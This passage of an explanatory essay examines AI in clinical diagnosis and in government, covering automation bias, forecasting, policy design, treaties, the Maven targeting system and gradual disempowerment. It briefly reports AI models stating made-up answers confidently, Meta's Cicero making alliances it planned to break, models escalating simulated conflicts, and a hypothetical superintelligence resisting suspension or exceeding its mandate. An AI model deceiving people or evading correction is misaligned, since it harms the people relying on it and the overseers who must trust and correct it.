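Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may look for evidence that supports it, and checking takes time that a busy clinic doesn't have. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

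Doctors may also get worse at work that a machine does for them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to highlight growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it matters most when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it.

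Penda saw some sign of the opposite. Among officers who had AI Consult, the share of visits in which its first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they learned to avoid the mistakes. The results may differ because the bowel software searches on the doctor's behalf, while AI Consult comments on what the officer has already written.

### Confident guessing

Automation bias is more dangerous when an AI states made-up answers as confidently as correct ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon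 is the new #1...* (October 2026).

These figures measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest makes about six errors, while one that knows 60 and guesses on 11% of the rest makes about four. In medicine the second might be safer, because a doctor can look up a missing answer but may not notice a false one. The test uses factual questions rather than patients, so it is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

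### People who consult a chatbot alone

A patient without a doctor has even less chance of spotting a bad answer, and may not know which symptoms to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain received written medical scenarios. Models that were given the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Users left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Newer models may ask better questions, but high scores on complete case descriptions don't measure this.

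On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, especially for children. They say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not ruled, and lawsuits cannot show how often such harm occurs or how many people got useful advice they couldn't have afforded otherwise.

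### Who is liable for a mistake?

In the United States, an injured patient who sues a doctor generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a competent colleague would have. It is unclear how an AI's advice changes that standard. Developers often require a doctor to make the final decision, which helps them argue that the doctor is responsible, even if the doctor had no practical way to check the AI's advice.

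Doctors may also face more blame for disagreeing with an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in a case about a missed brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share rose to 73% when an AI had spotted the bleed, and fell to 50% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow the AI even when it seems wrong.

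### Does a doctor's review make a better system safer?

Suppose an AI is usually right and the doctor cannot follow its reasoning. The doctor will correct some of its errors but also overrule some of its correct answers. If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct answers, then review changes accuracy by

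(1 − a)·c − a·w

If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor corrects five of its ten errors but overrules nine of its correct answers, accuracy falls to 86%. If the doctor overrules only three correct answers, accuracy rises to 92%. Improving on the AI gets harder as it becomes more accurate. When it is right 99% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its errors still lowers accuracy if they overrule more than about one in 200 of its correct answers.

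Some experiments suggest that having doctors review an AI's diagnoses would add errors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The physicians with access often didn't use its better answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, many outside medicine, and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

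Some evidence also suggests that doctors can make AI diagnoses more accurate. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues combined physicians' and language models' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than both the physicians and the models, because the two tended to make different mistakes. But the physicians diagnosed each case independently and a formula combined the answers, so the study did not test physicians deciding whether to approve an AI's diagnosis.

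This suggests that doctors should record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and investigate further when the two disagree. Doing so would protect their independent judgement from automation bias and give them regular practice at diagnosis. But it would also reduce the time AI saves, and would be less useful if AI came to make very few mistakes that doctors don't also make. A doctor can still contribute without understanding the AI's reasoning, for instance by noticing that the notes belong to another patient or that a proposed treatment would be dangerous if the diagnosis were wrong.

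Utah allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew certain prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, according to Politico's *Artificial intelligence is now prescribing medicine in Utah* (2026). Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can act without them. The company has bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Renewals are a relatively easy place to start, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. But even if all 250 renewals checked in a class were correct, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 80.

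## Could it plan policy and help states cooperate?

Advocates propose five uses for AI in government: forecasting the effects of decisions, designing policies such as taxes, finding agreement among citizens, making courts and public services fairer, and helping states negotiate and verify treaties. AI already forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters. The evidence on the other uses is thinner, and much of it comes from games and simulations. A doctor can often learn within weeks whether an AI's diagnosis was right, but a finance minister may never learn whether its advice was, because nobody sees what would have happened under another policy.

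### Forecasting the effects of decisions

Bostrom's case for delegating policy to a superintelligence rested on its ability to make predictions, and AI has quickly caught up with people at making them. Researchers usually compare AI with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for the few people who consistently predict world events well. Most of the political experts whose predictions Tetlock collected from the 1980s onwards did little better than chance.

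A typical AI forecaster breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and data, and has several language models estimate a probability. Another model then turns their reasoning into a single forecast. One such system, from Cassi AI, is statistically level with superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, as are systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

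ForecastBench turns a forecaster's errors into an index:

I = 100 · (1 − √B)

B is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to everything scores 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. He points out that all three scores are closer to guesswork than to omniscience. But the index is harsh. Someone who said 89% every time and was right 89% of the time would score only about 69.

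The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market's current price with each of these questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by mid-August, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. When a minister asks about a new policy, there is usually no market price for a forecaster to rely on.

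Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

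Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, in September. The Cup is weaker evidence than Wilson's comparison because a season has only about fifty questions and most of the human contestants are amateurs.

All these contests test predictions of what will happen. A government choosing between policies needs to know what would happen under each one, and Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* why this is harder. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one event is if another occurs). The experts Alexander interviewed think the systems have improved since then, but still rank them below superforecasters.

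Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a minister asks whether inflation will be high next year if the central bank raises interest rates this month. The correct answer may be yes even if raising rates doesn't cause inflation, because central banks raise rates when they see inflation coming. Alexander describes a possible solution, in which an AI forecasts the outcome for every combination of relevant circumstances and then compares cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. The method still fails if it leaves out a circumstance that matters, and most of the combinations never occur, so nobody can check the forecasts for them.

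The Forecasting Research Institute plans to test causal forecasts on Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which is impossible with real history. Success would show that an AI can distinguish what causes an event from what merely precedes it. It would be weaker evidence of how well the AI can forecast real economies, which don't follow a fixed set of rules. If a government can first try a policy in some randomly chosen districts, the trial will often provide better evidence than any forecast.

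Chaos also limits prediction. If small errors in a weather model double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. Some political questions, such as who will govern a country in 2050, are probably chaotic in this way. Many policy questions are easier to predict because they concern averages. Paris will almost certainly be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can predict its weather on a given day next July. Similarly, an AI might predict fairly well how much a fuel tax reduces driving without predicting anybody's journeys. Governments can also adjust policies as results come in, so they don't need forecasts that hold for decades.

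Forecasts can also change the events they predict. A widely trusted prediction that a bank will fail may cause a run on it. Harford adds that officials learn from making forecasts themselves, and cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. A government that left its forecasting to AI would lose this benefit.

### Designing taxes and other policies

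An AI that designs a policy searches many possible versions for the one that best meets a stated goal. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce tried this with income tax. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. They learned by trial and error how to earn more without working too hard. Meanwhile, an AI planner learned to set tax rates to maximize total output multiplied by a measure of equality.

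The planner's taxes did 16% better on this goal than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes. A planner that accounts for such tricks has an advantage over a forecast that assumes people won't change their behavior. When paid volunteers played a version of the game, however, the AI's taxes only matched Saez's on the same goal. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues replaced the simple workers with up to a hundred language-model characters based on census data, and again improved on Saez's formula. But both simulations used invented people, and a tax that suits them may not suit real people.

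*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, had real people choose the goal, at least indirectly. Four players received unequal sums and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. An AI trained on simulated players that imitated human ones searched for the way of dividing the fund that would win the most votes. The rule it found rewarded players for the share of their money they contributed rather than the amount, and gave almost nothing to those who put in less than about half. A majority of human players preferred this rule to each standard rule the researchers tried, including equal shares and returns in proportion to contributions.

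The researchers presented the work as a research method and did not recommend putting AI in charge of public policy. A later experiment by Koster and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, was encouraging about whether people can understand policies developed by AI. The team studied what the AI had learned and wrote a simpler rule that people could follow. Players preferred this rule to the AI's original policy.

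Outside a game, people disagree about what the goal should be. Suppose one tax plan yields an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.5, and another yields 80 and 0.7. The AI Economist multiplies the two numbers, so it would pick the second plan, with 56 against 50, but someone who cares more about output would reasonably pick the first. In 2019 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a federal minimum wage of $15 would raise pay for 17 million workers and eliminate 1.3 million jobs. People who accept both estimates can still disagree about whether to raise the minimum wage.

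Better forecasts would still narrow such disputes. The Budget Office estimated job losses at between about zero and 3.7 million, and many people who would support the policy at the low figure would oppose it at the high one. A superintelligence could also point out where a person's own views conflict, or suggest a policy they had not considered, such as topping up low wages from taxes. But being good at prediction would not enable it to show that jobs matter more than wages.

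Amodei thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might help poor countries grow as fast as several East Asian economies did in the late twentieth century. Those economies grew by about 10% a year after their planners got a few important decisions right, such as promoting exports. In what he calls a dream scenario, better decisions add 10 percentage points of growth and the spread of new technology adds another 10, so sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's current income per person within five to ten years.

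At the hoped-for growth rate of 20% a year, an income of $2,000 per person would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, just short of China's, which is about $13,000. If the 20% is growth of the whole economy and the population grows by 2.5% a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700 after ten years. It is also unclear how often bad advice is what keeps countries poor, since a corrupt minister can ignore an excellent plan.

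### Hayek's objection

An AI that could advise a finance minister might still be unable to run the whole economy. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether planners could set production and prices as well as markets do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that they could not, because no planner has the necessary knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Each manufacturer knows which of its own products can do without tin. A planner would have to collect that knowledge from all of them, and they may never have written it down.

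The economist Oskar Lange replied in 1967 that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second. But Hayek had already accepted that finding the best plan would be a matter of logic once somebody had all the facts, and he questioned how they would get those facts.

Modern computing also resolves part of that question, because sensors, payment records and AI agents can gather far more local information than was possible when Hayek wrote. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued to Amodei that companies such as Walmart and Uber are coming to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. But these companies learn from what people buy with their own money at market prices, and a planner who abolished the market would lose that information. Factory managers would also have reason to lie, as Soviet managers did when they understated what they could produce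 in order to get easier targets. An AI might catch many of these lies by comparing records, though it would be competing with managers who also had AI.

More computing power helps least with knowledge that does not exist until somebody tries something. For example, a woman who opens a café finds out whether the neighbourhood wants one, which even her neighbours may not know until it opens. Hayek developed this point in a 1968 lecture on competition as a discovery procedure. A superintelligence might guess better than she does. It might also open experimental cafés and close those that fail, but it would then be imitating a market rather than replacing it.

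Amodei doubts that AI could solve the planning problem, which he compares to a chaotic system. Even if it could, he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to it. Hayek's argument is much weaker against an AI that advises on a tax rate or a vaccination campaign, because those decisions leave most prices alone and governments already make them with incomplete knowledge.

### Finding agreement among citizens

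When people disagree about goals, an AI might help them find a position that most can accept. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with more than 5,000 people in Britain in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements meant to represent the views of the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

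Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that the system beats a skilled mediator. The system also doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on topic. A vague statement can win broad approval while leaving disagreements unresolved until someone has to write the law.

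Konya and colleagues tried related methods on a much harder conflict. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders* (2025) describes a process with about 138 participants in 2024, during the war in Gaza. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% on each side supported. However, peacebuilders are unusually willing to look for agreement, and the people who could end a war did not take part.

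Many citizens may also refuse to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch divided 1,850 people in Germany into two groups. One read about discussions that AI would help run, and the other about discussions that people would run. The first group was less willing to join and expected a worse discussion. Experience might change their minds, but a process meant to represent everyone won't do so if people who distrust AI don't take part.

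### Courts and public services

Amodei proposes using AI to assist judges and to monitor for violations of people's rights, without replacing anybody. Courts have to apply phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which no ordinary computer program can do. Human judges can, but they differ from one another and sometimes show bias. Amodei argues that AI is the first technology that could make such judgements repeatably, and that researchers could look for hidden biases inside a model in a way they can't with a judge.

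Judgements can be repeatable without being good. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges tended to be swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Some people would call the model's approach fairer, but others would say it defeats the purpose of having a judge.

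Researchers have studied whether older, simpler software could help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) estimates from past cases that an algorithm making these decisions in New York City could cut defendants' crime by up to 25% without jailing more people. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) reports on an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received computed risk scores for randomly chosen defendants. The scores did not significantly improve the judges' bail decisions. Judges, like doctors, benefit from a good prediction only if they know when to follow it.

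Fairness also has conflicting definitions. Suppose a tool labels defendants high-risk or low-risk, and in every neighbourhood 60% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group go on to reoffend. The label then means the same thing everywhere, which seems fair. But in a neighbourhood where half of defendants reoffend, the tool must label 80% of them high-risk, including 64% of those who would not have reoffended. In a neighbourhood where a fifth reoffend, only 10% of those who would not have reoffended get the label. Defendants wrongly labelled high-risk in the first neighbourhood have good reason to call this unfair. More accurate predictions would shrink the gap, but until they are perfect, somebody has to choose which kind of fairness to give up.

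Amodei imagines a public-service AI whose job is to get each citizen everything the law entitles them to. About one in five US workers who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a large benefit for low earners, don't claim it, according to the US tax agency. New York City made an early attempt at something similar with its official chatbot, but in 2024 the news site The Markup found it telling employers that they could keep part of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and an agency can test for them because questions about entitlements often have a correct answer. That makes this perhaps the most practical of Amodei's ideas about government.

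### Negotiating and enforcing treaties

Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to make international cooperation more necessary. Developers racing one another may skip safety tests, and countries may weaken their regulations to avoid losing business. As one remedy, they discuss favouring paths that give some actor enough of a lead to stabilise the world, by force if necessary, which raises questions about that actor's power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes gentler methods, in which AI helps rivals make agreements they already have reason to want.

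One of these is an AI diplomat that erases what it learns in a negotiation. Suppose two countries share a river. One needs at least 40% of the water and the other at least 50%, but each claims to need 60% because admitting the truth would weaken its position. The claims add up to 120%, and the talks fail. If each country instead told its real minimum to an AI delegate, the two delegates could split the spare 10% equally, announce shares of 45% and 55%, and erase everything else.

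Both countries would need proof that the delegates forget, and they would still be tempted to lie to their own delegates. If the first country gives its minimum as 48% and the second tells the truth, the first gets 49% instead of 45%. If the second also overstates its minimum by eight points, there is no deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in a similar bargain between a buyer and a seller, no set of rules can secure every worthwhile deal if both take part voluntarily and no outsider pays a subsidy. An AI could do better if it checked the countries' claims, for example by reading confidential water records that neither would show the other. An AI's ability to inspect secrets and then forget them may therefore matter more than its skill at bargaining.

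MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest "treaty bots" that verify and enforce agreements, automated armies built to obey a treaty, and surveillance that detects violations without revealing other secrets. They note that nearly every country would prefer a world without biological weapons, but that a ban is hard to verify. An AI inspector might help if governments let it in. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't have changed that decision.

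Stronger commitments also create risks. A treaty that machines enforce could continue after both sides regret it. A country could also commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack, which might deter attackers but would be disastrous after a false alarm.

The experimental evidence comes from games. Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, but *AI deception* (Park et al., 2024) showed that it had made alliances it planned to break. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), five language models ran imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts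 unpredictably, in rare cases with nuclear weapons. These models are old, but the studies give no reason to assume that an AI skilled at negotiating will be peaceful or honest.

### Leaving the hard problems to a superintelligence

Some people think alignment is the only problem worth working on now, so governments needn't prepare for most of the others. They argue that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve the remaining problems.

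MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a few more years of searching for drugs without it will make little difference in the long run. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late. But they argue that some problems will arrive before AI that could solve them. AI might flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods, or help a small group seize power, while it is still too weak to advise anyone on how to respond. If the group succeeds, it will also control the superintelligence that comes later.

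Some opportunities will also close early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last big space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years. New institutions take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives who take office before superintelligence arrives may still be in charge when it does. Good advice won't help officials whose procurement rules forbid them to use it, or who choose advisers for their loyalty.

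The clearest example is a bargain that the United States and China could make only before they know which of them will reach superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to sign. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, because the first 20% would already make it enormously rich.

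This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that early agreements will be wise. People who know little about a technology may set bad rules that last for decades, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making some space rules temporary. The bargain also needs a way to hold the winner to its promise after the loser can no longer enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that this is very challenging and hope that AI could help, but the AI would have to be good enough to do this, and both sides would have to trust it, before either had won.

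## Who would hold power if governments relied on it?

Ordinary people could lose power under a government that relied on superintelligence, even if the system did everything its operators asked. Officials might issue decisions that nobody else understood well enough to challenge. States that no longer needed people's work, taxes or military service would have less reason to look after them. A president or head of a company with an army of machines that followed their orders might be able to seize control without anybody else's help.

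### Decisions nobody can question

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do about those decisions. A government can be algocratic without machines having taken over. For example, a tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is partly algocratic, even if a person signs every letter.

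Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues that heavy reliance on algorithms weakens a government's right to be obeyed, even when the algorithms decide well. In his view, a government may force people to obey its decisions only if they can understand those decisions and take part in making them, and this reliance makes both harder.

His example comes from Amazon's warehouses. Warehouse workers traditionally put books with books and kettles with kettles. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, but the workers can't find anything without directions from the software. They know what the system is for but can't check a particular instruction. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks it is unacceptable for somebody accused of tax evasion. She needs to know more than that the software picks out likely evaders, and should be able to examine and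 dispute the factors that led it to pick her.

A person could review each decision, and a 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made by software alone. But the reviewer may not be able to follow the software either, and if only a few specialists can, everyone else has to trust them. Danaher also considers giving each citizen an AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms, but he doubts that this would restore much understanding, because people would then have to trust the assistant. He describes chess tournaments in which strong players were often poor partners for a computer because they overruled it too much.

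Danaher doesn't want governments to abandon algorithms, which can catch more tax evaders than an understaffed agency could and, if carefully built, may be less biased than an official. He sees a trade-off between good decisions and decisions that people can question. Someone who cares only about good decisions might gladly give up the ability to question them, but would still need a way to tell whether they were good.

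### Don't people already defer to experts?

Few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates or why a supreme court interprets a law as it does, but most accept that these institutions may make such decisions. Danaher argues that this deference is a compromise, which people should improve on if they can, and that AI may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* compares algorithms with older bureaucracies and finds that algorithms reach deeper into people's lives, while their workings and the people behind them are harder to see.

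Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that although most citizens can't check a central bank, legislators with economists on their staff can. They can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and choose a different one next time. These checks work because the overseers and the bankers have roughly similar minds, which Rost calls "cognitive comparability". Political theory has always taken this for granted because everyone who governed was human.

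The checks are also fairly independent. A secretive bank may still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its head even if the answers are poor. Suppose three bodies each miss half of the bank's serious mistakes. If each body's misses are random and independent of the others', one mistake in eight gets past all three. If they all miss the same mistakes because none can follow the bank's reasoning, half do. Rost expects something like the second case with a superintelligence, because every check would depend on an ability to follow its reasoning that the people doing the checking would lack.

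To test the idea, Rost imagines a superintelligence that has a limited task, such as verifying a treaty, and tries to do it. People have the legal right to suspend it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost applies six tests drawn mainly from political theory.

| Test | What could go wrong | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess its reasons | New political theory |
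| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Better methods of inspecting AI |
| Correction | It could resist suspension | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Freedom from domination | It could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
| Limited scope | It does everything better, so its mandate keeps growing | Independent courts that enforce the limits |
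| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Several systems that check one another |

The system's mandate could grow through steps that are each democratic but together leave elected bodies with little to do. Legislators might see that the system verifies treaties well and ask it to manage water supplies too. In an emergency, it might exceed its powers, and legislators might approve afterwards because the results were good.

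One objection is that a superintelligence was bound to fail these tests because they were designed for human rulers. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, so not everything fails the tests outright. That is a fair defence of the tests, but the conclusion also depends on how well people could understand the system.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that is too complex for people to follow. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, although the score's maker kept the method a trade secret. Disclosing the method would have solved much of that problem, but disclosure would not help if no human could follow a system's reasoning, which Rost expects of a superintelligence. On this view, a system limited to reasoning that people can follow would lose its advantage.

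That last step is questionable, because finding a good answer is often much harder than checking it. An accountant might never spot a tax loophole but could confirm it in ten minutes once an AI pointed it out. Governments could keep a good deal of control by acting only on advice they can check. This would work less well for advice that depends on thousands of small judgements, such as how to restructure an economy.

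People could also judge the system by its results, as patients judge a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. Rost considers this the most promising route, but warns that a powerful system could change society so much that nobody would know how things would have gone without it. It might also influence the statistics people use to judge it. Both problems are serious for economic policy but much smaller for tasks like paying pensions on time. Rost therefore suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can assess the results.

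### Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' laws

Governments have already begun to delegate some of their work to AI. Albania's Diella started in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named it minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Reuters reported that the government had not explained what human oversight there would be.

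The people who run government software may take bribes or favour relatives, even though the software itself gains nothing from either. In December 2025 the head of the state agency that developed Diella was put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts and are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but they give losing bidders a reason to want to know who controls the software.

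Diella's title could also confuse people about who is responsible. Chesterman (2026) warns in *From Slaves to Synths?* that if the law treated AI systems as persons, people could "hide behind synthetic fronts". A company that unfairly lost a contract could sue an AI minister with legal personhood, but could not collect damages if the software owned nothing. Albania has not made Diella a legal person. The decree that set up the post made Rama responsible for Diella's creation and operation, so in law "minister" is more a label than an office.

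The United Arab Emirates uses AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office's system links federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, tracks the laws' effects and suggests amendments. The government expects this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. In June 2025 it announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

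People still approve the laws, and a system that notices when two of them contradict each other is useful. But passing laws faster leaves less time for others to object. This reduces debate less in the Emirates, which have no elected parliament that can block legislation, than it would in a country where opponents use the delay to organise.

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States has used AI in decisions about whom to kill. Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), it helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. One strike during the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

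AI's part in that strike is unclear. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

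A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but fifty teams working in parallel would have had over an hour for each, so the pace alone doesn't prove that nobody looked. A human decision can also be made without a proper check. If the file on a building is years out of date, an officer who sees only that file will approve the strike whether a person or a program proposed it. To catch the mistake, the officer needs up-to-date information from another source and enough time to use it.

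Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate over such weapons. With a human "in the loop", the machine strikes only on command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts by itself and nobody can stop it. According to Amodei, Maven has a human in the loop. Even so, months after the deaths in Minab, the public could not tell which person or system had made the mistake.

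### Gradual disempowerment

Armies also want faster and cheaper forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders who compare people with AI will inevitably want to replace the people, and that operations will then become too complex for anyone to oversee. The argument is one case of a broader theory. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call it "gradual disempowerment", a slow loss of human influence in which no machine ever rebels. For governments, it goes roughly as follows:

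1. States serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because a state can't function without workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI gets better and cheaper at all of this work. Companies and armies that keep using people fall behind those that don't.
3. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and force from machines, so strikes and mutinies no longer threaten them.
4. Elections may continue, but AI increasingly produces the news that voters read and the laws that politicians pass. Losing influence over the economy makes it harder to keep influence over politics and culture, and the reverse.
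5. By the time people want to undo the change, they have lost the means to force it.

If half of a country's workers strike for a month, a government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers loses 40% of that month's income. If AI companies pay 90% of all taxes and workers pay the rest, the government loses 5%, and the trains still run without the strikers.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes how the same thing could happen inside organisations. A team of people and AI may produce work that fits human values less well than work by people alone. If the mixed team is also faster, it wins the contracts, and more of the economy comes to operate the way it does. Each customer gets a better price, so nobody has much reason to object.

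Some historical evidence suggests that states listen to the people they need. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, at the end of a war that had depended on both. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often give citizens little say, which political scientists call the resource curse. Haber and Menaldo disputed this pattern in a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. Rich countries also pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, largely because those people vote. Being useful to the state is evidently one of several sources of political power, and strong institutions may survive even if citizens are no longer useful in this way.

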